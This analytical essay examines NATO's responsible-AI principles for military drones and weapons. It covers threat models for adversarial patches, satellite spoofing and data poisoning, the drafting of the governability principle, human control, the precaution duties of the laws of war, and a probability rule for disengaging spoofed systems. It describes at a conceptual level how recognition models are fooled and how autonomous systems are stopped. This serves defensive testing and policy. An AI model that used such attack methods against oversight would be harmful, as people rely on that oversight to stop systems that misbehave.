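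Many attacks happen within the drone's use case. For example, a tank with a strange marking on the roof is still a tracked vehicle on open farmland in daylight. Spoofing is harder to classify, because a false satellite position can lead the drone away from the area where its makers tested it. But the drone was inside its use case when the enemy turned on the transmitter, and a tester can include that moment in a trial.

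The supplier's argument therefore fails for foreseeable attacks. It is stronger for attacks that nobody had thought of, since no tester could have included them.

A buyer can settle much of this in advance by specifying the opponent's capabilities in the use case. For the drone, the threat model might assume that the enemy can cover two square metres of a vehicle's upper surface with any printed pattern, broadcast false satellite signals from at least five kilometres away, and use a copy of the recognition software, but cannot reach the update server. This makes D specific enough for testers to search within it. If they find a printed pattern of that size that hides a tank, the drone has failed inside its use case.

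Wang and colleagues show how specific such a statement can be. Their attacker wants to hide a car, may change only a patch on its roof, and cannot use the test images to design the patch. They test one attacker who has a publicly available model and similar training pictures but does not know the defence, and another who knows both the defence and the trained model. A buyer could find a wider list of threats in NIST's taxonomy (2025), which includes data poisoning as well as evasion, the type of attack in all the experiments above.

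The objection remains, because a supplier could write a threat model that assumes a weak opponent with limited means. Sometimes a buyer will have honest reasons to accept a modest threat model. Kunertova pointed out that the trend towards cheaper warfare makes shielding and hardening difficult, since they add cost and weight and reduce endurance. An army that expects to lose many drones may prefer having more of them to having better-protected ones. With a written threat model, its commanders would at least know which attacks the tests left out.

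A buyer who wants more can point to two of NATO's phrases. A reconnaissance use case that omits the enemy is arguably not "well-defined", because a reader cannot tell whether it covers a painted tank. Testing also has to continue for the "entire life cycle", so an attack discovered after delivery should be added to the threat model. A supplier that could reasonably claim surprise the first time could not do so a year later.

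### NATO's research on AI vulnerabilities

A good threat model requires knowledge of real attacks, and one ministry may have seen very few. NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which connects about 6,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, has tried to pool that knowledge. In March 2023 its Information Systems Technology panel started a one-year "exploratory team" on securing AI-enabled systems, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE’s AI Expertise*. Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville of MITRE, an American research organisation, led the team. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals for this team and a second one, which worked on faster adoption of AI.

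The security team built on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI. Liaghati said in DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’* that the team was matching a few of NATO's own use cases with attacks on real industry or government systems. In one ATLAS case, two people exploited a facial recognition system at Shanghai's tax authority and took $77 million over two and a half years. Armies writing threat models can learn from this case that such an attack doesn't require a hostile state.

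The team made sharing information about vulnerabilities an early priority. Liaghati said executives at Microsoft and Google had told the team that they could not simply call each other about a flaw that probably affected both companies. The team wanted a protected way to exchange such findings within NATO and among the organisations that use ATLAS. It also planned to develop exercises in which testers play the attacker. Liaghati warned that traditional cybersecurity methods work much less well against these threats than people assume.

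NATO intended to use the findings in its next strategy update. The published summary of the 2024 revision contains less about manipulation than its predecessor, so any influence the security team had is hard to see from outside. Liaghati hoped the team would grow into a research task group, a more formal three-year arrangement.

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, a paper available from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, won the best paper award at one of the panel's symposia. It treats robustness as important to the availability and integrity of any military system, and argues that decision makers must be able to document how a system reached its recommendations. In May 2026 the Fraunhofer researchers presented their camouflage work in Bath, at a conference arranged by the organisation's information systems committee. They offered the software partly as a tool for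 defence organisations to test their own detectors. An army could print the patterns on cloth and fly its drone over soldiers wearing it, though the researchers had not yet carried out such a physical trial.

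## What the governability principle requires

Testers cannot try every possible attack, so an army also needs a way to deal with a drone that goes wrong in the air. NATO's governability principle addresses this. It commits NATO and its members to develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions". The applications must also permit "appropriate human-machine interaction". It must be possible to notice and prevent unintended consequences, and to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour.

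### The four parts of the principle

The requirement about intended functions limits how a commander may use even a drone that works perfectly. Suppose its makers designed it to report vehicles to an operator who checks each report. An army complies if it writes this function down and uses the drone for it. A unit would breach the principle if it sent the drone's reports straight to an artillery battery, even if every report turned out to be correct.

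A night flight over a town is a harder case. The drone would still be performing its function of looking for vehicles, but in conditions in which nobody had tested it. The governability principle might not forbid that flight, although nobody could then call the drone reliable. The U.S. rule for weapons is stricter. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires commanders to use weapons with autonomous functions in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification.

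Human-machine interaction covers what the operator can see, understand and tell the drone to do. The drone would satisfy this part of the principle if the screen showed when it had lost its satellite signal, and if a trained operator could order it home with one obvious command. It would breach it if the operator had to search through menus for that command while the drone flew on. Cases in between depend largely on what counts as "appropriate" interaction. For payroll software, a weekly report to an administrator may be enough. The American directive is more specific about weapons, requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

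NATO requires the ability both to detect unintended consequences and to avoid them. An army that compares the drone's reports with photographs a week later can detect mistakes, but by then the artillery may have fired. It would satisfy this part of the principle if something prompted a check in time, such as a warning that the drone's stated position no longer matches the landmarks below it. Nobody can foresee every consequence, so a reasonable reading is that an army needs some means of catching those it could foresee.

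Unintended consequences also differ from unintended behaviour. If the drone correctly reports a truck and the truck turns out to be carrying refugees, the software has behaved as intended, but an attack on the truck would still be an unintended consequence. NATO tied disengagement and deactivation to unintended behaviour, so it is debatable whether that provision covers a spoofed drone whose components all work as designed.

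To satisfy the last part, somebody or something must be able to intervene once the drone misbehaves. A disengaged drone breaks off its task but keeps flying. Deactivating it in mid-air would probably make it crash. Because NATO wrote "such as", a milder step might also be enough, for example cutting the drone's connection to the artillery while it continues to film. A drone that nobody can influence after take-off, and that cannot stop itself, would breach this part. But NATO requires only the ability to intervene, which an army with a working stop command still has even if it decides not to send the command.

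### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2021

Much of the principle matches an older American text. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, proposed five principles for military AI, the last being that systems should be "governable". The board's *AI Principles* contains the final wording, and Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) preserves an earlier draft. The Pentagon announced its own version in February 2020 in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

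| Text | What to detect and avoid | How to stop a system | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Board's final text, 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Pentagon, 2020 | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
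| NATO, 2021 | "unintended consequences" | "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended behaviour" |

The board's final text therefore contained both "human or automated" and "escalatory". The Pentagon removed both, and NATO restored neither.

The phrase "human or automated" was a late compromise. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), discussion on the day of the vote centred on the "off switch question" before the board approved the principles unanimously. Breaking Defense reported that board member Milo Medin said the draft had already allowed for a person to stop a system, but that fellow member Danny Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Klare wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) that some members thought the draft left too much to chance.

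Hillis got the word "human" added, but it was followed by "or", so the text did not require a human to be involved. Another member, Michael McQuade, said the language was neutral on whether a person, a simple automatic system or an AI controlled the off switch.

The Pentagon's deletion therefore changed less than it might seem. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) cited it as an example of a change that could be contentious. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the differences to lawyers and said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the proposal. He was largely right about this phrase, since a force could rely entirely on an automatic cut-out under either version, though the Pentagon's version doesn't clearly state that both methods count.

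Removing "escalatory" did not narrow the principle either, because the board had written "escalatory or other", but it left the Pentagon's and NATO's versions without a warning about escalation. In the supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the board worried about unintended interactions with an adversary's systems, and about AI systems setting each other off as trading programs do in a stock market "flash crash". Klare explained that governability particularly concerned arms control specialists because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, above all in a nuclear crisis.

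NATO made several changes to the Pentagon's wording. The Pentagon had promised to "design and engineer" AI to fulfil its intended functions, while NATO wrote "developed and used", which extends the duty beyond engineers to commanders. NATO also left out the word "deployed", so it must be possible to stop a system during trials as well.

The mention of human-machine interaction is also new, as neither the board nor the Pentagon had included it under governability. NATO has not explained the addition, but one of the 11 United Nations principles that its innovation official cited in 2020 deals with human-machine interaction, so the phrase may come from there. The addition restores a reference to people, after the Pentagon had removed the word "human" from the principle. However, interaction is weaker than control, and NATO did not say that the person who interacts with a system must be the one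 who can stop it.

NATO also loosened the text in other ways. It made disengagement and deactivation examples of what a force might do, and it wrote that applications will "allow for" the ability to detect unintended consequences. Breaking Defense had understood the board's draft to mean that a system should diagnose its own faults, which the publication considered beyond the AI of 2019. Under NATO's wording, someone watching the drone from outside could detect unintended consequences.

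### How governability differs from human control

Public debate about military AI mostly concerns whether a person controls each use of force. The governability principle is related to that question but does not settle it.

NATO's governability principle does not require the strictest form of control, in which a person approves each attack before it happens. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of the scale, speed and cost of the interactions. Prior approval also does not guarantee governability. For example, an operator might approve a missile launch against a tank, but the missile might lock on to a bus on the way. If nobody can divert the missile and it cannot abort by itself, the operator's approval does not prevent it from hitting the bus.

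Under supervision with a veto, the system acts unless a person stops it. This is closer to governability, but it needs someone who is watching and can react in time, whereas an automatic cut-out could satisfy NATO's wording. A veto is also of little use if the operator can't detect the problem. For example, the operator of a spoofed drone has no reason to intervene if the screen shows the drone where it should be.

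"Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, and it has no agreed definition. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes disagreement over whether the term should apply to the whole weapon, to critical functions such as selecting targets, or to each attack. Meaningful human control usually requires the operator to know enough to make an informed decision. The institute considers it unclear whether a veto, or even approval of every target, would be enough. Meaningful human control concerns the quality of a person's decision, while a system can be governable even if no person makes a decision at the moment it stops.

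An off switch would allow deactivation but would not provide the other things NATO asks for, such as a way to notice that something is wrong. NATO does not strictly require an off switch either, since it mentions deactivation only as an example. The board had considered whether the Pentagon should be able to disable every AI system completely. It pointed out that the Pentagon already used weapons without AI that nobody could turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. An artillery shell is one such weapon. But the board also thought it reasonable to worry about AI that learned to disobey commands, and it said its wording responded to both concerns.

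Press reports made the American principles sound stricter than they were. The Washington Times (2020) described a blanket policy that a human monitor could override the technology "at all times". Neither a reference to a human monitor nor the phrase "at all times" appears in the Pentagon's text. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Shanahan summarised the principles more modestly, saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour.

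### Three test cases

The table illustrates these differences with an air-defence gun that fires automatically while its crew watches, an armed version of the drone that has lost its radio link, and software that recommends targets to an officer.

| | Air-defence gun | Drone without a link | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person approve each attack? | No | Not after the link fails | Yes |
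| Can a person veto an attack? | Yes, if quick enough | No | Yes |
| Is there meaningful human control? | Disputed | Hard to claim | Depends on the officer's time and information |
| Can a person switch it off? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it be governable? | Yes, if the crew or a cut-out can stop it in time | Yes, if it can stop itself | Yes, if someone can notice bad recommendations |

Speed is the main difficulty with the gun. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 3 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds, which leaves little time to approve each shot. The crew can instead let the gun fire and intervene if it fires at the wrong target, such as a friendly helicopter. If they need two seconds to react and the gun fires 50 rounds a second, it fires 100 rounds before they stop it. NATO does not say whether that is good enough. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive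 is more specific, requiring that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Someone must still decide what is unacceptable, but a crew that could react only after the helicopter had crashed would clearly not meet the standard.

Humans cannot control the drone once the link is lost, but it can still be governable. Its software could break off the mission after 30 seconds without contact and fly the drone home. The Arms Control Association, an American group that publishes Klare's article, had asked the board to require that autonomous systems deactivate automatically if they lose contact with their operators. The board's final text allowed such a function but did not require it, and NATO's text does the same.

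When a drone loses its radio link, nobody can tell it to stop, so it has the ability that NATO requires only if it can detect that it is going wrong and break off by itself. An army that can stop its drone only by radio therefore does not have a governable drone when the enemy is jamming. A supplier might argue that losing the link is not unintended behaviour, because the drone was built to continue without contact, but the drone is doing what its makers intended only while it continues correctly.

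Errors in the targeting software could go unnoticed even though it seems to be under the firmest control, with an officer who approves every attack and can close the program at any time. Suppose an update causes it to rank ambulances as military trucks. If it produces 80 recommendations an hour, the officer has 45 seconds for each and may approve many of the wrong ones without noticing the error. Switching the program off would not withdraw the recommendations that have already reached other units. To make the software governable, the army needs a way to spot the pattern, perhaps by having a second team check a sample, and a way to withdraw the bad recommendations. The parts of the principle about detection and "steps" are more useful here than the part about deactivation.

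### What NATO left open

NATO specified neither who or what should stop a system, nor how quickly, nor what state the system should then enter.

The first of these gaps allows very simple devices. Medin suggested ordinary software with if-then rules to monitor a less predictable AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared such hardware to the gear that kept old fighter planes' machine guns from firing when the propeller blade was in the way. These simple devices can work without a radio link and faster than a person, but they react only to problems their designers anticipated.

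The acceptable delay depends on the system. Two seconds may be too long for the gun. A longer delay is usually acceptable for a reconnaissance drone, although at 25 metres a second it will travel 15 kilometres in ten minutes, which could take it across a border.

A safe state is just as hard to define in general. The gun can hold fire, but that may be the most dangerous choice if a real missile is approaching. The drone can circle until its fuel runs low. It can return to base, but a false satellite position would send it to the wrong place. Landing at once avoids a collision, but might let the enemy capture the drone and its recognition model. The board anticipated some of this when it wrote that a system outside its intended domain may need to ask an operator for guidance or halt, depending on the case.

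There is a good case for leaving these matters open. NATO wanted one set of principles for all AI applications, and no single time limit or safe state would suit both a payroll program and an air-defence gun. The American directive gives more detail but has a narrower scope. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover ordinary reconnaissance drones. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

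There were also political reasons for open wording. When Stanley-Lockman compared American allies in August 2021, only the United States had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. France had published detailed views, Britain and Canada were still developing theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands were at an early stage. Two months later, 30 governments had to agree on one text, and a rule that a person must approve each attack could easily have delayed agreement. The 32 current members can all apply the principle without first settling their differences over autonomous weapons. NATO also intended to supplement the wording with more detailed practices.

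One objection to the governability principle is that a government can comply with it on paper. A defence ministry could write that the operator can deactivate the drone from the ground station, that the screen shows its status and that the manual lists its functions. It could cite this as proof of governability without ever testing the stop command on a jammed link. NATO requires testing under reliability but does not mention it under governability. A ministry could close this gap by treating the stop function as part of the drone's safety, which must be tested, but the governability principle does not require it to do so. *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the board's 2019 principles good overall and expected the challenge to be putting them into practice.

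Open wording can also hide disagreement. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* observes that national AI strategies share some terms, but that it is unclear how far states would agree on how to apply them to a specific military use. Suppose two allies are flying drones over the same valley when jamming cuts the control links to both sets. One country's drones circle in place, while the other's fly home through the same airspace. Both countries can call their drones governable, but the drones may collide. NATO adopted common principles partly so that its members' forces could operate together, and the governability principle would not have helped them do so in this case.

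The objection is strongest on proof. It makes sense to let each country choose between a human operator and an automatic cut-out, or between circling and returning home, because the best choice depends on the system. It is much harder to justify letting a country claim that it can stop a system without showing that it can. Until NATO's review board supplies the detail, a buyer has to put it in the contract. For the drone, the contract must state who or what can stop it, within how many seconds and into which safe state, and require the supplier to demonstrate this with the radio link down.

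## Whether suspected spoofing obliges forces to disengage a system

Suppose a drone has just reported a tank's coordinates when a warning appears that the drone's satellite position may be false. The coordinates could be kilometres out, or the warning could be wrong. NATO's governability principle does not oblige the operator to stop the drone, although there is a plausible argument that it does. The laws of war come closer to creating such a duty, but it applies to attacks rather than to the drone itself.

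### The argument from governability

The argument has four premises:

1. Governability requires forces to be able to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour.
2. A spoofed system behaves in unintended ways.
3. Suspicion of spoofing is enough to trigger the principle.
4. If forces must have the ability to disengage a system, they must also use it.

If all four are true, the operator has to disengage the drone as soon as the warning appears.

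The premise about ability is nearly right, but NATO mentions disengagement only as an example, so the argument could show at most that the operator must take some action.

Spoofing can send a drone over a different valley from the one the army wanted. This behaviour is unintended when judged against the drone's purpose, but not when judged against its design, since every component has worked correctly on false signals.

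Purpose is a more convincing standard than design for judging whether behaviour is unintended. A learned model that labels a painted tank as a truck is also working as designed. If only departures from the design counted, almost no mistake by such a model would be unintended behaviour, and the principle would cover little besides programming errors and broken parts. The principle also begins with "intended functions", and reporting tanks in the wrong valley is not one of the drone's. A supplier could best answer that NATO mentions "unintended consequences" separately, and that a false report belongs there. But avoiding those consequences would usually require the same intervention.

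The premise holds only for a drone that an enemy has succeeded in deceiving. If the drone's software detects the false signals and rejects them, the drone is behaving as intended, even though somebody has tried to spoof it.

NATO's wording does not support the claim that suspicion is enough. Forces must be able to take steps "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour", which means the system has to show that behaviour. Suppose the drone is flying at 25 metres a second and its reported position jumps three kilometres in one second. The drone cannot move that fast, so the system has demonstrated unintended behaviour even if nobody knows the cause. An intelligence report that the enemy has moved a transmitter into the area is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show unintended behaviour by the drone.

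This result is awkward because the most dangerous spoofing is often the least visible. An opponent who shifts the false position gradually may never cause such a jump. NATO also wants forces to be able to "detect and avoid" unintended consequences, which implies that the principle aims for action before the damage occurs, but this phrase also describes an ability.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from being able to disengage a system to having a duty to do so. NATO in effect requires the ability, but it has set no probability of spoofing, time limit or list of circumstances that would oblige a commander to use it. Its 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan does not specify any of these either.

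A defender of the argument could object that requiring an ability is pointless if forces may always decline to use it. This objection is persuasive in clear cases. NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability also requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI, and a commander who knowingly passed the drone's false coordinates to the artillery would hardly have shown care. But a careful commander may sometimes keep a suspect system running because stopping it would be worse.

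The argument therefore fails, because suspicion is not enough and the ability to disengage a system does not imply a duty to do so. This does not mean forces are free to ignore a warning, because NATO left existing obligations unchanged and its lawfulness principle refers to international humanitarian law (the laws of war).

### The duty to take precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Under the same article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

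The protocol binds 174 states but not the United States, as the law professor Michael Schmitt noted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), on West Point's Articles of War blog. Most of America's closest allies are among the 174. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also lists the duty to cancel or suspend as a rule of customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

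Unlike the governability principle, Article 57 contains a duty to act. But the duty is to stop an attack, and an unarmed reconnaissance drone does not attack anything. If the operator suspects that the drone's reported position is false, the artillery may have to hold fire on the coordinates it supplies while the drone goes on filming. With an armed drone, suspending the attack may well mean disengaging the drone.

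Article 57 also opens with a broader rule that forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC but writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this rule has legal force of its own and extends to troop movements and manoeuvres. On this reading, the rule also covers a reconnaissance flight. It could give the operator a reason to bring down a drone that might crash into a town, but little reason to bring down a drone over empty fields.

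Several people usually share responsibility for an attack. In Quéguiner's account, intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and those who decide on the attack are responsible for negligent decisions. In practice, this gives the drone's operator a duty to pass on the warning, because a battery commander who receives the coordinates without it has no reason to check them.

Being deceived by the enemy does not excuse the attacker. Camouflage, decoys and jamming are generally lawful ruses of war, but Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that they do not reduce the other side's duties of distinction and precaution. Some ruses do break the law. During the Second World War, British forces fed German intelligence false reports that led bombers to hit populated areas, believing they were military targets. Quéguiner noted that some lawyers think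 the protocol would now forbid this. An enemy who shifts the drone's coordinates onto a village might also be acting illegally, but the artillery would still have to check its target.

Kwik proposes that the main responsibility for precautions should sometimes shift to the deceiver, depending on whether the deceiver could foresee the harm. This would help courts assign blame afterwards, but it would be of little use to a commander deciding whether to fire, because the commander cannot assume that the enemy will take precautions on the army's behalf.

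For autonomous weapons, the ICRC believes that the duty begins well before any warning appears. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This includes an air-defence gun in automatic mode but not a drone that only navigates by itself. The user of such a weapon must understand how it would react to deception such as spoofing. In the ICRC's view, activating it without being able to sufficiently predict its effects would be like firing blind and would violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An army that had never tested its gun against false radar signals would struggle to show that it understood how the gun would react to them.

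The ICRC also gives a legal reason for the ability to disengage a system, which NATO requires. Users must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, so designers need to let them monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. An automatic cut-out does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution. When a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the user to choose a different one if that is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

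These are the ICRC's interpretations, and it wants states to write several of its recommended limits into a new treaty. Other lawyers deny that the rules on precautions require human judgment in targeting. But the duty to cancel an attack applies equally to a manually fired battery, so it does not depend on who is right about autonomous weapons.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

Quéguiner wrote that attackers who are in doubt must obtain more information, and that bombing a target on the mere suspicion that it is military violates the principle of distinction. A commander who suspects spoofing before an attack has this kind of doubt, because even if a reported tank is real, the coordinates may be those of a farmhouse.

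Quéguiner applied this standard to American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003. US forces relied on intercepted satellite phone signals to find them, but a leader may have changed phones, so tracing a phone did not necessarily locate its owner. The drone's operator has a similar problem because a satellite position is also indirect evidence and an enemy can falsify it.

Lawyers disagree about how much doubt may remain after the checks. Quéguiner required the commander to be "convinced" that the target is military. Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, argued that some doubt does not bar an attack and that there is no single threshold. Armed forces have used phrases including "reasonable certainty" in American rules for Iraq, "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes and "substantial doubt" in the British manual. Schmitt asks whether a reasonable attacker would proceed in the circumstances,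 which allows more uncertainty when the target is valuable and less when a mistake would do great harm.

The US Department of Defense took a similar view when it revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department's announcement, *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Just Security), describes a new subsection on these precautions. So even under the more permissive American view, a commander who suspects spoofing and has time to check the coordinates must do so.

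Emanuela-Chiara Gillard wrote in a report for the think tank Chatham House that the word "apparent" "sets a high threshold" once an attack is under way. But she also wrote that people carrying out an attack must report new facts that could affect the assessment of civilian harm, and that the attack should then be interrupted. *Proportionality and Doubt*, a reply published by Just Security, observes that "interrupted" means the same as "suspended", so serious doubts about the facts are enough to suspend an attack.

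The exchange concerned excessive harm to civilians rather than mistaken targets, but Article 57 uses "apparent" for both. A spoofing warning is plainly a new fact, and it bears on both questions, since a commander who does not know where the shells will land cannot estimate how many civilians are nearby.

NATO has acted this way itself. On 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO aircraft had been attacking a convoy when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. According to Quéguiner, the planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. The convoy turned out to contain both military and civilian vehicles, and NATO cancelled all further attacks. The planners responded correctly to their doubts, but only after the first strikes, and Quéguiner added that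 they could still be liable for not having had those doubts earlier.

An attacking force can sometimes intervene even after releasing a weapon. At a press briefing that month, NATO described a pilot who had released a guided weapon at a radar site, noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

The law is fairly clear that a force that suspects spoofing must make feasible checks before an attack and, if the doubt is serious, hold the attack while it makes them. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and other circumstances, so a crew with a missile ten seconds away need not send an aircraft to look. The law does not set a general duty to switch off the suspect system.

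### A rule for deciding when to stop

Commanders therefore have considerable discretion, above all where no civilians are at risk. They can use a simple rule from decision theory. Let p be the probability that an enemy has deceived the system, C_stop the cost of stopping a system that is in fact sound, and C_go the cost of continuing with one that is in fact spoofed. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop, because it does harm only if the system was sound. Continuing has an expected cost of p × C_go. Stopping is the better choice when:

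p × C_go > (1 − p) × C_stop

This rearranges to:

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_go)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the commander does not have to put a price on either.

Suppose the drone is sending coordinates to an artillery battery near a village. Stopping it needlessly would lose an hour's view of a road, while continuing with a false position could put shells on houses. If the commander considers the shelling ten times as bad as the lost hour, the threshold for stopping is a spoofing probability of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

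Suppose the crew of an air-defence gun suspects that an enemy is feeding false signals to its radar. Stopping the gun when the signals are real might let a missile hit a crowded base, while continuing when they are false might only waste ammunition. If the first mistake is five times as bad as the second, stopping is justified only when the probability of spoofing is above 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%.

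To apply the rule, the operator also needs to know how likely spoofing is after an alarm. Suppose the enemy spoofs 1% of flights, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of spoofed flights and 5% of unspoofed ones. Over 10,000 flights, it would raise an alarm on 90 of the 100 spoofed flights and 495 of the 9,900 unspoofed ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

A probability of 15% is above the drone's threshold of 9%, so the operator should stop the drone even though the alarm is probably false. The same probability is far below the gun's threshold of 83%, so a crew with an equally good detector should keep the gun running. A duty to stop every suspect system, or a duty to wait for proof, would therefore be a mistake in one of the two cases.

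The rule assumes that stopping a spoofed system ends the danger without causing other losses. That may be false for a drone that flies home when told to stop, since it would steer by the false position and might cross a border. If stopping a spoofed drone causes a loss of S, the threshold rises to C_stop/(C_stop + C_go − S). With C_stop at 1, C_go at 10 and S at 5, the threshold is about 17%, so an alarm that is 15% likely to be real no longer justifies stopping. An army that wants its operators to act early should therefore choose a safe state that does not depend on the suspect signal.

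Schmitt's legal test also weighs the value of the target against the harm from a mistake. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, offered formulae for such judgments but warned against reducing targeting to "mechanical deterministic calculations". The law limits where the decision rule can apply. Once it is apparent that the coordinates are those of a farmhouse full of civilians, no value of C_stop can justify firing. A commander also may not rely on the odds in place of a feasible check.

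The costs are also easy to distort. A Just Security article warns that commanders may, even unconsciously, give too little weight to civilian lives and too much to their own military advantage. A commander who wants to keep firing could overstate the cost of a needless stop and so raise the threshold. An army can reduce this risk by agreeing on cost ratios for typical missions in advance, when nobody is under pressure to fire.

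### How the likelihood of interference changes the answer

The 1% figure has a large effect on the result, and it depends on where the drone flies. With the same detector, the probabilities are:

| Flights that the enemy spoofs | Probability of spoofing after an alarm | Probability of spoofing without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

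For the drone near the village, an alarm justifies stopping once the enemy spoofs more than about 0.6% of flights. For the gun, an alarm justifies stopping only if the enemy spoofs the radar more than about 22% of the time. If the enemy spoofs half of the drone's flights, the operator should stop even when no alarm sounds, because the detector misses some spoofing and the chance that the drone is being spoofed is still 9.5%, just above the threshold. In such an area, the army should not let its artillery fire on satellite coordinates from the drone without another source.

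An air force on a peacetime exercise in Portugal and an army on the front line in Ukraine would therefore be right to treat the same alarm differently. Kunertova notes that satellite jamming, communications blackouts and electronic warfare are shaping combat in Ukraine, and expects such threats to grow as NATO relies more on AI-enabled command. But jamming is different from spoofing, so a unit that loses its satellite signal every day has good evidence that the enemy has transmitters but still needs to estimate how often the enemy sends false positions.

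Friendly forces may also set off the alarms. Participants in Kunertova's expert workshop considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and electronic warfare was among their most preferred responses. In such a battle, NATO's transmitters could interfere with its own drones, causing the detector to raise more false alarms than it had in testing. If the enemy spoofed 10% of flights and the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, the probability that an alarm was real would fall from 67% to 33%, but the operator near the village should still stop.

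An army can estimate how often its drones record false positions by checking the recorded positions against landmarks in the drones' pictures after each flight. If 40 of the last 400 flights in a sector had false positions, 10% is a reasonable starting figure, though it could go out of date within hours if the enemy moves its transmitters.

### Deliberate false alarms

The strongest objection to a duty to disengage is that an enemy could exploit a rule meant to limit the damage from manipulation. If an army always stops its drones when it suspects spoofing, an enemy can easily ground the fleet by arousing suspicion, without deceiving the drones.

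Kwik describes a fictional version of this tactic in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). An enemy arranges for a vendor to hand out toy turtles with a pattern that makes the software in an army's automatic sentry guns classify them as rifles. The guns shoot dozens of civilians on their way home from a market. The army withdraws all the guns for fear of a repeat, so the enemy has removed them without attacking any. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did 3D-print such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90% certainty.

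Kwik also suggests that an enemy could make surveillance software detect dozens of civilians who are not there, so that the attacker wrongly concludes that a strike would be illegal. The enemy would then be exploiting the rule on precautions, which is meant to protect real civilians.

False alarms about navigation might be easier to produce. Suppose the enemy transmits weak imitation signals that set off the drone's detector without moving its calculated position, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 50%. The enemy then gains whether operators act on the alarms or ignore them. Out of 9,900 sound flights, 4,950 now produce an alarm, so if operators stop every time, they lose half their flights. If they recalculate, they find that only 90 of 5,040 alarms are real, or 1.8%. This is below the 9% threshold, so they should ignore the alarms and accept that 90 of their drones will carry on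 with false positions.

Graded responses are a good answer to much of this objection. The operator can let the drone keep filming but withhold the coordinates it reports from the artillery. If this does a tenth as much harm as a full stop and prevents the same shelling, the threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 10), or about 1%, so withholding the coordinates is worthwhile even when only 1.8% of alarms are real. The 4,950 false alarms would do the army no more harm in total than 495 needless full stops, which is the harm it suffered before the enemy's campaign began.

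The operator can then look for other evidence, as NATO did with the convoy in 1999. If a second drone or a soldier with a map confirms the tank's location, the artillery can resume fire. The enemy still gains from the delay. NATO's check took more than 20 minutes, and a mobile missile launcher could drive several kilometres in that time. Graded responses also require a system with intermediate settings, because a drone that can only fly its mission or shut down leaves the operator with the original dilemma.

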